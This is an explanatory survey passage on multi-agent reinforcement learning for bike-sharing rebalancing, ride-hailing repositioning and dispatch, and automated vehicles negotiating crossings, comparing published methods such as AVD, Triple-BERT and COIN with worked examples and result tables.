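Trucks eventually did better when they learned where to drive as well as how much to load. Liang and colleagues compared a policy that learned both with one that learned only the loading and chose routes by a simple rule, sending the fullest trucks to the emptiest stations and the emptiest trucks to the fullest. The rule did better early in training, but the learned routes later outperformed it.

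### Deciding the next station after loading

The single policy chooses the next station when the truck arrives, before it starts loading. If moving 20 bikes takes 20 minutes, another station may have run empty by the time the truck leaves.

*Dual Policy Reinforcement Learning for Real-time Rebalancing in Bike-sharing Systems* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) splits each truck's decision in two. One deep Q-network chooses the stock level when the truck arrives, and a second uses the latest state to choose the destination after the truck has finished loading. The method trains the two networks jointly, and the state marks which kind of decision each truck is making.

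With 60 stations, the two networks would need 3 + 60 = 63 outputs instead of the 180 needed to value every pair of stock level and destination separately. In simulations, the dual policy lost less demand than optimisation models with fixed periods and learners with a single policy or with simultaneous loading and routing decisions.

*DeepBike* (Yin, Kou and Cai, 2024) applied a deep Q-network to a larger system, with 16 trucks and about 500 stations in Chicago. Each truck received a new decision when it needed one.

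### Adaptive Value Decomposition

Unlike the method of Liang and colleagues, Adaptive Value Decomposition (AVD), by Li and colleagues, allows trucks to make decisions simultaneously. Every ten minutes, trucks that have finished their last action choose a new one, while the others continue theirs. The state includes the progress of each unfinished action, so a truck one step into a three-step trip has a progress of one third.

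The program stores every ten-minute step as a separate record, even when a truck is continuing an earlier action, so it can discount rewards by time. In the training target, as Li and colleagues write it, the maximum runs over new actions for all trucks, including those in the middle of a trip. Unless the program restricts those trucks to their current action, it may overestimate the value of the next state.

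AVD also allows the number of trucks to change. A standard QMIX network has a fixed number of inputs, so a program trained for four trucks cannot simply add a fifth. AVD uses attention layers, which can combine information from any number of trucks, and then applies the same small network to each one. The team value is a weighted sum:

Q_team = Σ ( |wᵢ| Qᵢ + bᵢ )

Another network calculates the weights wᵢ and the constants bᵢ from the state. Taking the absolute value of each weight keeps the mixing monotonic. But the weights do not depend on the trucks' actions, so in any one state AVD is still a sum of one term per truck, and it fails the two-station test for the same reason as VDN.

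Shared networks also make trucks in similar situations choose the same action. To counter this, AVD groups the stations into as many clusters as there are trucks and starts each truck at the centre of a different cluster. At every decision, it also adds random noise to the 32 numbers the network uses to represent each truck's situation.

Each truck receives only its own random numbers, so this randomness alone cannot make two identical trucks separate more than half the time. Their different starting points may keep them apart for several trips.

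### London and Washington

Li and colleagues tested AVD on simulated bike-sharing trips based on London data from August 2023 and Washington data from January 2025. They divided each city into regions and kept each truck inside one region. Each vehicle carried only five bikes and travelled at 12 kilometres an hour, which is closer to a cargo bike than to the trucks in the Montreal study. The reward was the number of successful rentals, with no penalty for customers who found no free dock.

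In five London regions where stations started 20% full, customers made 6,765 rentals without rebalancing. AVD raised the total to 7,224 with two trucks per region and 7,335 with four. Independent learners reached 7,023 and 7,037 with the same numbers of trucks. The ten extra trucks therefore added 111 rentals under AVD but only 14 under independent learning.

The table gives the extra rentals compared with no rebalancing. For Washington, the figures are totals from four tests with initial stocks of 5%, 7%, 10% and 15%, in which customers made 1,142 rentals without rebalancing. VDN+ is VDN with the same truck networks as AVD. The zoned plan gives each truck its own cluster of stations.

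| Method | London, 20% stock: two / four trucks | London, 30% stock: two / four trucks | Washington: two / four trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 171 / 297 | 148 / 311 | 72 / 109 |
| Zoned plan | 217 / 407 | 221 / 408 | 52 / 55 |
| Independent learners | 258 / 272 | 181 / 190 | 96 / 90 |
| VDN+ | 335 / 454 | 287 / 419 | 155 / 189 |
| QMIX | 349 / 408 | 306 / 376 | 108 / 138 |
| AVD | 459 / 570 | 383 / 587 | 185 / 244 |

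AVD had the highest total in every column. Li and colleagues write that independent learners did worse than the greedy rule, which is true with four trucks but not with two. The greedy rule ranks stations by their balance of rentals and returns and accounts for the other trucks' actions, and with four trucks this limited coordination helped more than anything the independent learners had learned.

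The reason for AVD's lead over VDN+ is less clear. The truck networks in VDN+ also receive the full state, so they could in principle learn the weights and constants that AVD calculates separately, and AVD can represent little that VDN+ cannot. AVD's weighted form may be easier to train, or some of the difference may be chance, since Li and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs. QMIX has a more flexible mixing function but did worse than VDN+ in every four-truck column, so a lack of flexibility in mixing does not seem to have been the main constraint.

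Li and colleagues tested the measures meant to keep trucks from taking identical actions by removing them from AVD in London with four trucks. Rentals fell from 7,335 to 7,243 at 20% stock and from 8,445 to 8,333 at 30%. The measures accounted for between a sixth and a fifth of AVD's gain over no rebalancing. Li and colleagues removed all the measures together, so the test does not separate the effect of the noise from that of the different starting points. AVD without the measures still did slightly better than VDN+, which kept them in these tests.

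Varying the number of trucks by time of day worked well. With four trucks per region from 7 to 10 a.m. and two from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m., AVD served 8,407 rentals at 30% stock. With three trucks throughout, which uses the same number of truck-hours, it served 8,354. With four throughout, it served 8,445, so the operator could cut truck-hours by a quarter by switching from four constant trucks to the varying schedule and lose 38 rentals.

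Li and colleagues also trained a policy with four trucks and ran it with three, without retraining. It served 8,372 rentals, 18 more than the policy trained with three. The difference is too small to show that training with more trucks is better, but the policy clearly did not depend on having exactly four.

### Giving each truck its own zone

The zoned plan in the table divides a region's stations into one cluster per truck and uses an optimisation-based rule, with no learning, inside each cluster. In London's third region, with four trucks and 30% stock, it served 1,622 rentals, compared with 1,610 for AVD. It also served more rentals than AVD there, 1,614 to 1,605, when the number of trucks fell from four to two during the day.

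The zoned plan won more often against the other learning methods. With four trucks, it beat QMIX in six of the ten London comparisons (five regions, each at two stock levels). It beat VDN+ in three and tied with it in one. At 20% stock, doubling the fleet added 190 rentals under the zoned plan, more than under any other method.

Li and colleagues suggest that separate working areas reduce conflicts between trucks. Zones solve the harbour and museum problem by assigning each station to one truck in advance, but they also prevent a truck from helping its neighbour. Suppose a region has two zones and two shortages each morning, and each truck has time to fix one shortage, which saves four rentals. Zoned trucks save eight rentals if the shortages are in different zones, but only four if both are in the same zone.

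Trucks without zones can reach any shortage, but they save eight rentals only if they choose different shortages. If the shortages fall in different zones on 80% of mornings, trucks with zones save an average of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 rentals. Trucks without zones do better only if they choose different shortages more than 80% of the time. With more trucks, there are more ways for two of them to choose the same shortage, so zones can become more useful as a fleet grows, provided that demand stays reasonably even between zones.

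In Washington, by contrast, the zoned plan gained only 55 rentals with four trucks, compared with 109 for the greedy rule and 244 for AVD. Bikes were scarce there, with initial stock as low as 5%. A truck confined to a cluster with few spare bikes may have had little to move, but Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. They note only that the simpler methods were sensitive to demand and starting stock.

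Zoning can also be combined with learning. AVD's London trucks were confined to administrative regions, which Li and colleagues chose partly because trips in and out of each region nearly balanced. Liang and colleagues describe earlier work that grouped stations into clusters and trained a rebalancing policy within each. These arrangements limit coordination to a few nearby trucks, and most conflicts are likely to be between trucks that are near each other.

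### When one truck is enough

No coordination between trucks is needed if one truck can cover the area. Scarpel, Pettena and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Dynamic Rebalancing in Dockless Bike-Sharing Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for a single truck serving 4.6 square kilometres of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Customers could leave electric bikes anywhere, and the truck moved between cells of 300 by 300 metres. In each cell it could drop off a charged bike, recharge or pick up a bike with a low battery, drive to a neighbouring cell or wait. It had to finish each action before choosing another.

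The reward was based on a forecast of departures and arrivals, which classified cells as short of bikes, stable or in surplus, rather than directly on lost trips. The truck earned 1 for dropping a bike in a cell that was short and 2 if this made the cell stable, and it lost 0.5 for adding a bike to a cell in surplus. This gave it feedback right after a delivery instead of hours later, when a customer might have found no bike.

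Scarpel and colleagues compared the truck with an idealised plan that redistributed all bikes instantly at 1 a.m. and 1 p.m. A failure here means a customer found no usable bike within walking distance.

| Bikes in the area | Daily failures, twice-daily plan | Daily failures, learning truck |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 140 | 40 |
| 500 | 51 | 12 |
| 700 | 35 | 3 |

The truck prevented the most failures, 100 a day, when bikes were scarce, at 300. It prevented the largest share of failures, 91%, when there were 700 bikes.

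By these figures, a second truck could prevent at most 12 more failures a day with 500 bikes and at most three with 700. It could prevent more with 300 bikes, but some of those 40 failures may come from having too few bikes in the whole area, which more trucks would not fix. With 500 bikes, failures peaked around 8:30 a.m. and 5:30 p.m., so a second truck might be useful mainly at those hours, like the extra rush-hour trucks in London.

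However, Scarpel and colleagues chose an area that one truck could realistically cover and left fleets of several trucks to future work. The experiment therefore does not test whether a larger area needs several learning agents or just several zones with a truck in each. It also does not compare the learned policy with a simple rule that reacts during the day, such as driving to the cell with the worst forecast shortage, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from learning and how much from working all day instead of twice a day.

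A single learner can also plan for a much larger system. In *SmartFlow Reinforcement Learning and Agentic AI for Bike-Sharing Optimisation*, Sreevatsa K, Raveendran and colleagues trained one deep Q-network agent in a simulation of New York's Citi Bike. The agent sets the high-level rebalancing strategy, and separate parts of SmartFlow handle tactics and communication.

Shared bikes or scooters that could drive themselves to the next customer would remove the need for trucks but multiply the number of moving vehicles. If each of 500 bikes in the Cambridge area were an agent, all of them might respond to the same shortage. As with idle cars, a central program could instead decide how many bikes to send from each cell to its neighbours. With about 50 cells and at most four neighbours each, it would choose at most about 200 numbers per step. To show that 500 separate learners were worthwhile,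 an experiment would have to compare them with such a program on the same trips.

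## Fleets of hundreds or thousands of vehicles

A team reward can work for two or four bike trucks, but its noise grows with the fleet. If n cars have daily revenues that vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, and a better choice by one car adds d to the total, then

signal-to-noise ratio = d / (σ√n)

The car can find out which of two choices is better by trying each on half the days and comparing the averages. The difference reaches twice its standard error after 16nσ²/d² days. The table uses 10 for both σ and d, as in the earlier example with 1,000 cars.

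| Cars | Noise in daily team revenue | Signal-to-noise ratio | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| 10 | 32 | 0.32 | 160 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 0.03 | 16,000 |

In the largest fleet, which has 1,000 cars, the comparison for one car takes 44 years of simulated days, and the other 999 would have to keep their policies fixed throughout.

Sharing one network helps because each day then contains 1,000 small experiments instead of one. With a team reward, the combined signal and the noise both grow in proportion to the number of cars, n, so the number of days needed for training stays about the same as the fleet grows. With local rewards, the noise grows only with √n, which makes the signal-to-noise ratio about 32 times better for 1,000 cars. However, a local reward leaves out a car's effect on the others.

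In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Driver Vehicle Dispatching and Repositioning Problem* (2019), Holler, Vuorio and colleagues compared rewards based on each driver's own revenue with rewards based on the whole fleet's, using simulations built from Chengdu orders. With 100 drivers, a deep Q-network scored 53,255 with individual revenue and 48,532 with fleet revenue. A simple rule that favoured expensive orders and moved idle cars at random scored 49,563. In a separate test with more than 1,000 drivers, PPO scored 286,135 with individual revenue and 261,059 with fleet revenue.

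Holler and colleagues suspect credit assignment, but they also point to discounting as a possible cause. Decisions follow one another more quickly in a large fleet, so rewards many decisions away are discounted very little, which can make training unstable. In a small task with 20 drivers, PPO did slightly better with the fleet reward. Hoppe and colleagues' taxi experiments are also consistent with shared rewards working less well in large fleets, since no run with a plain team reward succeeded with 100 cars.

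### One value for each cell

Cars waiting in the same place at the same time are interchangeable, which makes the problem much smaller. Lin and colleagues used this in their 2018 repositioning study. Their simulator of Chengdu had about 5,356 idle cars at each step but only 504 hexagonal cells. Each car's input was its cell, the time, and the number of cars and orders in every cell, so all cars in a cell had the same input and policy.

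Their contextual deep Q-network goes a step further. Once a car has arrived in a cell, it makes no difference where it came from, so every move into that cell can have the same value. The network therefore needs one value per cell instead of seven, one for each possible move. Its training target for moving to cell d is

r(d) + γ max Q(s′, c)

The maximum is over the cells c that the car could choose next, which are d and its neighbours. The reward r(d) is the average revenue of the cars that arrive in d, as in the two-order example.

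A single list of values also makes it easy to stop cars from swapping places. A car may move only to a cell whose value is at least as high as that of its present cell. If cell A has a value of 12 and cell B a value of 9, cars can go from B to A but not from A to B. A second filter removes impossible moves, such as driving into a lake.

The rule doesn't stop all the cars in B from choosing A. In the Q-learning version, 10% of actions remain random even after training, partly to avoid this. The actor-critic version instead gives each allowed move a probability. Randomness works much better here than it did for the two bike trucks. If 100 cars each leave a cell with probability 0.4, about 40 leave, with a standard deviation of only about 5.

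### Letting an optimiser choose the numbers

Lin and colleagues had judged it intractable to train a controller that decides how many cars to send from each cell to each neighbour. Their third method gets around this by learning the cell values with the actor-critic method and leaving the numbers to an optimiser. Let y be the number of cars that make each allowed move. The optimiser maximises

Σ (value of destination − cost of move) × y − λ × (mismatch between cars and expected orders)²

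The number of cars leaving a cell plus the number staying must equal the number now in it. Without the second term, every car would go to the best neighbouring cell. The mismatch is calculated over groups of neighbouring cells, because a car can also pick up passengers in nearby cells. Lin and colleagues call the method linear programming, although the squared term makes the problem quadratic. The optimiser allows fractions of cars and rounds them afterwards.

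The table shows results for Chengdu when every move cost 0.6 yuan in fuel. Revenue is after fuel costs and is scaled so that revenue without repositioning equals 100. The historical rule sends cars to nearby cells in proportion to what cars there earned in the past.

| Method | Revenue | Requests served | Moves per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repositioning | 100.0 | 81.8% | 0 |
| Historical rule | 106.2 | 90.0% | – |
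| Independent deep Q-network | 110.8 | 92.5% | 606,932 |
| Contextual deep Q-network | 112.5 | 94.9% | 562,427 |
| Contextual actor-critic | 112.7 | 94.7% | 408,859 |
| Actor-critic values with optimiser | 113.6 | 95.3% | 304,752 |

The historical rule achieved almost half of the best method's revenue gain. The optimiser added only 0.9 points to the actor-critic's revenue, not much more than the variation between tests, but it cut the number of moves by a quarter. One reason is that separate random choices can send some cars from A to B directly and others through C, while an optimiser that compares both routes avoids the detour.

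Blocking moves to lower-valued cells also mainly reduced driving. When Lin and colleagues removed that rule from the actor-critic method and made moves free, revenue fell only from 115.3 to 114.8, but the number of moves rose from 460,586 to 704,568. Changing the reward had a larger effect on revenue, which fell to 105.8 when each car was credited with its cell's total revenue instead of an equal share, because too many cars went to the busiest places.

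The comparison of algorithms in these experiments is now mostly of historical interest, but combining learned values with a central optimiser is still common.

### Replacing the other cars with a distribution

Mean-field methods go further than treating cars as interchangeable by replacing all the other vehicles with a summary of what they do. Yaodong Yang and colleagues introduced mean-field Q-learning in 2018. Each agent learns a value Q(s, aᵢ, ā), where ā is the average action of its neighbours. If cars have seven possible moves, ā is a list of seven numbers giving the share of neighbours making each move, even though twenty neighbours have 7²⁰ possible joint actions.

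The approximation assumes that an agent's value is the average of its pairwise interactions with its neighbours. Expanding each interaction around the average action leaves no first-order error, because the neighbours' deviations from that average sum to zero. The remaining error depends on the squares of the deviations, so it is small if the interactions change smoothly or the neighbours act alike.

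Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee*, use the distribution of the whole fleet instead of an average action. In each interval, one of three things happens to a car:

- With probability p, the policy sends it somewhere else.
- If it stays available, it finds a passenger with probability m and ends up at that passenger's destination.
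- Otherwise it keeps cruising nearby.

If μ(i) is the share of cars in zone i, the share in zone j after one interval is

μ′(j) = Σ μ(i) [ p(i) u(i→j) + (1 − p(i)) m(i) Φ(i→j) ] + μ(j)(1 − p(j))(1 − m(j))

The sum runs over all zones i. u(i→j) is the share of repositioned cars that the policy sends from i to j, and Φ(i→j) is the share of passengers in i who travel to j. This version uses zones and ignores small random differences in where cars stop. Jusup and colleagues use continuous coordinates, which they approximate with a grid when they calculate.

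For example, suppose zone A has 60% of the cars and zone B has 40%. The policy moves a fifth of A's cars to B and none of B's. Half of A's remaining cars and three quarters of B's original cars find passengers, and half the trips from each zone end in the other. Zone A then has 51% of the fleet: 12% from trips within A, 24% from cars still cruising there and 15% from trips that started in B. The calculation is the same for 100 cars as for 18,000.

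### How large the error is

The calculation assumes that random choices average out exactly. Earlier theory gives an error on the order of 1/√L for L cars, so a fleet 100 times larger has a tenth of the error bound.

A mean-field model has a large error with only two bike trucks. If both trucks choose between the harbour and the museum at random, each station gets one truck on average, so the model predicts no lost rentals. The actual average is two lost rentals.

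A big fleet can have the same problem locally. In Jusup and colleagues' experiment, 18,000 cars cover 471 usable zones, an average of about 38 per zone. If cars were placed at random, the count in a typical zone would vary by about six cars, or 16%. The theory for fixed environments also does not cover all the uncertainty in passenger demand, and Jusup and colleagues call bounds for that case an open problem.

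They also assume that all vehicles are identical and follow instructions, that the platform knows each vehicle's location, that every trip ends within one 20-minute interval, and that passengers who find no car in their interval leave.

### Requiring cars to spread across the city

A policy that maximises matches will tend to leave quiet districts without cars. Jusup and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the entropy of the distribution of available cars, which is highest when the cars are spread evenly. They give rivers and parks no weight in this measure. With two zones, the standard entropy is 0.69 for an even split and 0.33 for a 90–10 split, so a minimum set at half the highest value would just rule out the 90–10 split.

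During training, the program adds λ log(h − C) to the reward, where h is the entropy and C is the floor. This term falls without limit as h approaches C, which keeps the entropy above the floor. But the guarantee applies to the predicted spread over the whole city, so an individual zone can still be empty.

Jusup and colleagues tested the method on an area of central Shenzhen from 4 to 10 p.m., using 2016 taxi data. One version used a fixed model of how cars and passengers find each other, and another learned the model from simulated experience. The learned version usually did better, by up to 5% on most measures. Raising the entropy floor from zero to half the maximum entropy reduced the share of cars with passengers by less than 5% in the best case.

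Spreading the cars also helped with unexpected demand. In one test, 1,300 people requested cars in a normally quiet corner of the city. Policies with a floor served 70% to 85% of them, while two linear-programming methods and a fleet that did no repositioning served 30% to 40%. The learned policy without a floor did worst. With 5,200 requests, every policy served less than half.

On an ordinary processor, the trained policy took 15 seconds to direct all 18,000 vehicles, while the linear programs took 12 and 19 minutes. But the linear programs were weak baselines, since they did no better than leaving cars where they were. The experiment also included no other multi-agent learner, so it shows that mean-field training can handle a fleet of this size but doesn't show that it is better than the alternatives.

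### Scoring by agents, matching by a central program

Repositioning can tolerate a few extra cars in a zone, but dispatch cannot send two cars to one passenger. A common solution is to let the agents score their options and have a central program choose among them. If yᵢⱼ is the score for giving request j to car i, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the program makes that assignment and 0 if it does not, the program maximises

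Σ xᵢⱼ yᵢⱼ, with Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every request and Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every car

The constraints allow each request at most one car and each car at most one new request. This is a bipartite matching problem, in which every link joins a car to a request.

| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Car 2 | 9 | 3 |

If the cars chose for themselves, both would take request A. The matching program compares the total scores of the two possible assignments. Sending car 1 to A and car 2 to B scores 10 + 3 = 13, while sending car 1 to B and car 2 to A scores 8 + 9 = 17, so the program chooses the second. It also sends two cars to different requests when both have the same score for each request, which a shared policy with no random choice could not do.

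Tobias Enders and colleagues built this into their method in *Hybrid Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems* (2023), which Hoppe and colleagues later extended with a scheduled team reward. An agent can also reject a request, so the fleet can turn down an unprofitable trip even when a car is free.

Matching prevents two cars from being assigned the same request, but they can still compete for passengers where they end up. Suppose two trips to the same suburb each score 10, but only one car will find a passenger for the way back, so the pair is worth 14. Replacing one of them with a city-centre trip worth 6 would bring the total to 16. The program compares 20 with 16 and sends both cars to the suburb. As in value decomposition, the sum of separate scores leaves out how one choice changes the value of another. To avoid this, each car's scores would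 have to account for the other cars.

### Triple-BERT: one policy for the whole fleet

If a central program already chooses the assignments, the cars may not need to be separate learners. Zhao and Li (2025), in *Triple-BERT*, tested this in a ride-sharing simulation where each car can carry three passengers with different trips. The reward combines fares, payments to drivers, lateness and extra travel time. With 1,000 cars and ten requests, there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but the policy never has to list them:

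1. One small network turns each car's location, free seats and current passengers into a vector. Another does the same for each request.
2. BERT, a network design from language processing, updates every vector using information from all the other cars and requests.
3. Two smaller networks process the cars and the requests separately, and multiplying their outputs gives a score for each pair.
4. The program turns each car's scores into probabilities for taking each request or none, and matching finds the assignment with the highest product of probabilities.
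5. In training, two critics estimate the value of the whole assignment. The training target uses the lower estimate, a precaution against overestimation from an algorithm called TD3.

The third step saves a lot of computation. For 1,000 cars and 200 requests, it takes 1,200 passes through the small networks and 200,000 simple multiplications, instead of 200,000 passes through a larger network. With up to 2,000 cars and 500 requests, a decision took less than 0.2 seconds.

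A single controller is harder to train because it generates less data. In a simulated half-hour with one decision a minute, it produces 30 records, while 1,000 separate cars produce up to 30,000. Zhao and Li therefore first train the networks in step 1 with independent Q-learning, using one network for all cars and a local reward. They then start central training with the fleet's total reward. Without the first stage, the central policy failed to converge and scored lower than every multi-agent method.

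Zhao and Li attribute this to a lack of data. Credit assignment may also contribute, because the policy update multiplies the probabilities of all the chosen pairs by the same estimated value. If 100 good assignments and one bad one happen together, they all get the same signal, and treating the fleet as a single agent doesn't remove that noise.

### Results in Manhattan and Queens

Zhao and Li trained the policy on one half-hour of Manhattan taxi requests from July 2024 and tested it on other half-hours from the same day, with 1,000 cars. They compared it with five multi-agent methods. DeepPool and BMG-Q both use independent Q-learning, and BMG-Q adds information about neighbouring cars. HIVES uses QMIX, and CEVD adds up values that include those of neighbouring cars. The fifth method is from Enders and colleagues. The last column shows results from a separate test in Queens with 500 cars.

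| Method | Manhattan reward | Requests served | Minutes to pickup | Queens reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPool | 12,724 | 91% | 7.8 | 5,223 |
| BMG-Q | 13,036 | 92% | 7.6 | 5,362 |
| HIVES | 12,365 | 89% | 8.0 | 3,561 |
| Enders and colleagues | 12,042 | 90% | 7.9 | 4,544 |
| CEVD | 13,158 | 94% | 7.4 | 4,389 |
| Triple-BERT | 14,730 | 98% | 5.7 | 5,578 |

Triple-BERT's reward in Manhattan was 12% higher than the next-best method's, mostly because cars reached passengers sooner. Its lead was largest when demand was high and cars were scarce. In a test with 6,775 requests, its reward was 19% higher than CEVD's when the fleet had 1,500 cars and 8% higher when it had 2,000, without retraining. In Queens, where requests were further apart, its reward was 4% higher than the next-best method's.

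Another experiment appears to weaken the case for central control. Triple-BERT, the central policy, has an input layer that learns how much weight to give each input. When Zhao and Li gave the same kind of layer to DeepPool, the oldest independent method, its reward in the training half-hour rose from 13,332 to 14,570, compared with 15,388 for Triple-BERT. The change closed about 60% of the gap between the two. The other three methods that train centrally gained almost nothing from it.

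Triple-BERT is also much larger, with 16 million parameters to DeepPool's 20,000. Size alone doesn't explain its lead, since HIVES is equally large, but no multi-agent learner in the comparison used the BERT network. Some of the remaining lead may come from seeing the whole fleet rather than from training it as one agent. CoopRide's results also depended heavily on the information its zones received about one another. Zhao and Li add that three of the older methods were designed for simpler rewards, which may have put them at a disadvantage. They did not test a rule that involves no learning, such as matching each passenger with the nearest car.

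### One Step is Enough: dispatch without a critic

The same two researchers took the opposite approach in *One Step is Enough*, which uses no critic. Training instead compares each car's immediate reward with the other cars' rewards in the same minute. Each car is still an agent, and a matching program still makes the assignments.

The usual advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s). If every car has nearly the same future value at a given time, the two value terms are the same for all of them and disappear when training subtracts the fleet's average. What remains is

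Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

For example, if four cars earn 6, 2, 0 and 0, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.45, so their advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The method adapts group relative policy optimisation, which trains language models by comparing several answers to the same prompt. It compares the cars in the fleet instead, so the simulator does not have to repeat the same situation.

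The argument holds only if the cars are identical and cooperate fully, and if a car's present location soon stops affecting its earnings. For this, new trips must carry cars to all parts of the area within minutes, much faster than demand changes. Training also penalizes growing inequality in the cars' total earnings, which pushes the fleet towards the condition under which the argument holds.

If that condition fails, where a trip ends still matters. Suppose two trips have the same immediate reward, but one ends downtown and the other in a suburb where the next passenger is 20 minutes away. The one-step method gives both trips the same advantage. *One Step is Enough* argues that the method is not short-sighted, because its formula is derived from the long-term objective and the difference in future values is negligible under the stated conditions.

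Measured future earnings varied by only 13.45% across starting locations. For a car that expects to earn 10 in the next half-hour, however, that is about 1.3, which could be more than the difference between two available requests. The proof shows that the cars' values are close in relative terms, but the choice between requests depends on the absolute difference.

The method had the highest reward in most of the 24 half-hour tests in Manhattan, with a network of only 20,000 parameters. A variant that used each car's earnings for the rest of the half-hour did slightly worse, partly because one late order could distort a car's total. Independent PPO also performed fairly well, but MAPPO, whose critic has to process the whole fleet, failed to converge.

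Both papers report the same Queens test. Triple-BERT, the central policy, had a reward of 5,578 and served 72% of requests. The one-step method, whose network is about 800 times smaller and was trained on local rewards, had a reward of 5,522, or 1% less, and served 67% of requests. The Manhattan tests used different periods, so their scores are not comparable.

Both methods use shared networks to score pairs and a matching program to make the final choice. The information that goes into the scores and the reward that trains the networks therefore matter more than whether the cars are called separate agents. For dispatch, there is good evidence for a central matching step, but much less for training the whole fleet as a single agent.

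### What central control requires

A central dispatcher needs current data on every car and request. For Triple-BERT, this includes each car's location, free seats and current passengers, and when it can next accept a request. Ride-hailing platforms already collect most of this data to assign trips. The communication load is modest, since 1,000 cars each reporting once a minute send about 17 messages a second in total.

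Reliability is a bigger concern. Zhao and Li note that Triple-BERT is more sensitive to a single point of failure than traditional multi-agent methods because its decisions depend on information about the whole fleet. Methods that score each car separately also stop assigning requests if the matching program fails, but a missing report from one car does not change the other cars' scores. An operator could keep a simple local rule as a backup.

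Someone must also have the authority to direct the vehicles. A company that owns an automated fleet can do this easily, but human drivers can refuse to move to another district. Jusup and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of full compliance does not hold for today's drivers, and they leave competition between fleets to future work. Two competing companies could each match their own cars perfectly and still send too many between them to the same station, unless they shared their plans or a third party coordinated them.

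## Merging, crossing and giving way on the road

When two automated vehicles from different companies meet at a crossing, no shared dispatcher decides which goes first. They have a second or two to settle it, and each usually has to infer the other's plan from how it moves.

### The crossing game

Suppose two cars reach a crossing without signals at the same moment, and each can go or wait. The table gives car 1's reward first, then car 2's. A car that waits while the other goes loses 3. If both wait, each loses 5, and if both go, they collide and each loses 100.

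| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 goes | −100, −100 | 0, −3 |
| Car 1 waits | −3, 0 | −5, −5 |

The game has two good outcomes, both Nash equilibria, in which one car goes and the other waits. Two cautious drivers do fairly well in the game of Chicken, but here they end up at a standstill.

Under a rule that lets each car go first half the time, each car loses 1.5 on average. Without such a rule, the cars could choose at random. If the other car goes with probability q, a car loses 100q on average by going and 3q + 5(1 − q) by waiting. These losses are equal at q = 5/102, or about 4.9%, which gives a third equilibrium. The cars then both wait in 90% of encounters and collide in about one in 416, and each loses 4.9 on average, more than three times its loss under the rule.

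### Sound policies that clash

Now suppose fleet A has learned that the car on the right goes first, and fleet B that the car on the left does. Within either fleet, every encounter goes smoothly. When a car from A meets one from B, the result depends on where they come from:

- If the A car is on the right, both rules tell their own car to go, and the cars collide.
- If the A car is on the left, both rules tell their own car to wait, and nobody moves.

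Emergency braking would prevent the collisions but leave the cars at a standstill, because it does not determine which one goes first. If fleet B has 10% of the cars, fleet A has the rest, and cars meet at random, 18% of encounters are between the two fleets. Neither company would find the problem by testing its policy against copies of that policy.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) explains why an agent's success against copies of itself predicts its performance with other players better in some games than in others. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. When players share goals, there may be many good joint plans, and players who follow different ones can fail badly.

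### What the cars observe and what earns a reward

If cars can exchange messages and want the same thing, one can announce its move and the other can adapt. Many learned driving policies have to work without messages. *COIN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for training groups of automated vehicles, gives each car 91 numbers. Nineteen describe the car's own motion, its distance from the road edge and its next two checkpoints, and the other 72 are laser measurements of its surroundings out to 50 metres. The numbers don't include any other car's destination.

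The reward affects how much collision risk is worth taking. COIN's cars earn reward for progress and speed, plus 10 for arriving, and lose 5 for a collision or for leaving the road. Counting only the rewards for arriving and colliding, a car that would otherwise never get through gains by going as long as the chance of a collision is below two thirds. With the payoffs in the crossing game, that limit is about 5%.

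Some methods add the neighbours' progress to a car's reward. Suppose pushing into a gap saves a merging car 3 seconds and delays its neighbours by 4 seconds on average. If the reward gives weight w to the neighbours' time and 1 − w to the car's own, pushing in raises the reward only when 3(1 − w) is greater than 4w, that is, when w is below about 0.43. CoPO, which Zhang and colleagues compare with COIN, learns such a weight during training, much as CoopRide does for city zones.

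### COIN: one critic for the car and one for the group

COIN trains a shared policy with two kinds of critic. One estimates the car's own future reward from its own observation. The other receives the states and actions of all cars and estimates the future average reward of the group. The actor learns to maximise

Q_own + (Q_group − b)

where b is the group value predicted without knowing this car's action.

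As with the averaged rewards in Csömör, the group reward gives other cars little weight. With 30 cars, a loss to one other car counts only about 3% as much as the same loss to the car itself.

The group critic has two extra modules. One learns to predict how each other car will affect a given car's next observation and reward, and the other sets how much attention to give each car on the road. Zhang and colleagues trained each method eight times in the simulator MetaDrive and tested it in 160 episodes per scenario. In the table, the first number is the percentage of cars that reached their destination and the second is the percentage that collided. TD3 is an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. TraCo estimates each car's contribution to the cars within 40 metres.

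| Method | Crossing, 30 cars | Roundabout, 40 cars | Bottleneck, 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 70.0 / 18.0 | 67.0 / 10.5 | 71.5 / 11.1 |
| IPPO with a central critic | 65.7 / 24.4 | 71.6 / 20.2 | 70.1 / 14.2 |
| CoPO | 75.2 / 16.4 | 69.0 / 11.8 | 70.6 / 10.6 |
| Independent TD3 | 72.7 / 21.8 | 81.1 / 12.1 | 87.9 / 6.6 |
| TraCo | 73.1 / 19.2 | 72.1 / 13.9 | 86.4 / 6.1 |
| COIN | 88.8 / 3.9 | 90.7 / 3.2 | 96.3 / 1.6 |
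| COIN without the two modules | 67.6 / 22.7 | 80.1 / 8.2 | – |

COIN had by far the fewest collisions, although one car in 25 still crashed at the crossing. Giving IPPO a central critic increased collisions in all three scenarios, so fleet-wide information did not help by itself. COIN without its two modules still had a group critic but did worse than independent TD3 at the crossing, so the modules seem to account for most of COIN's gain there.

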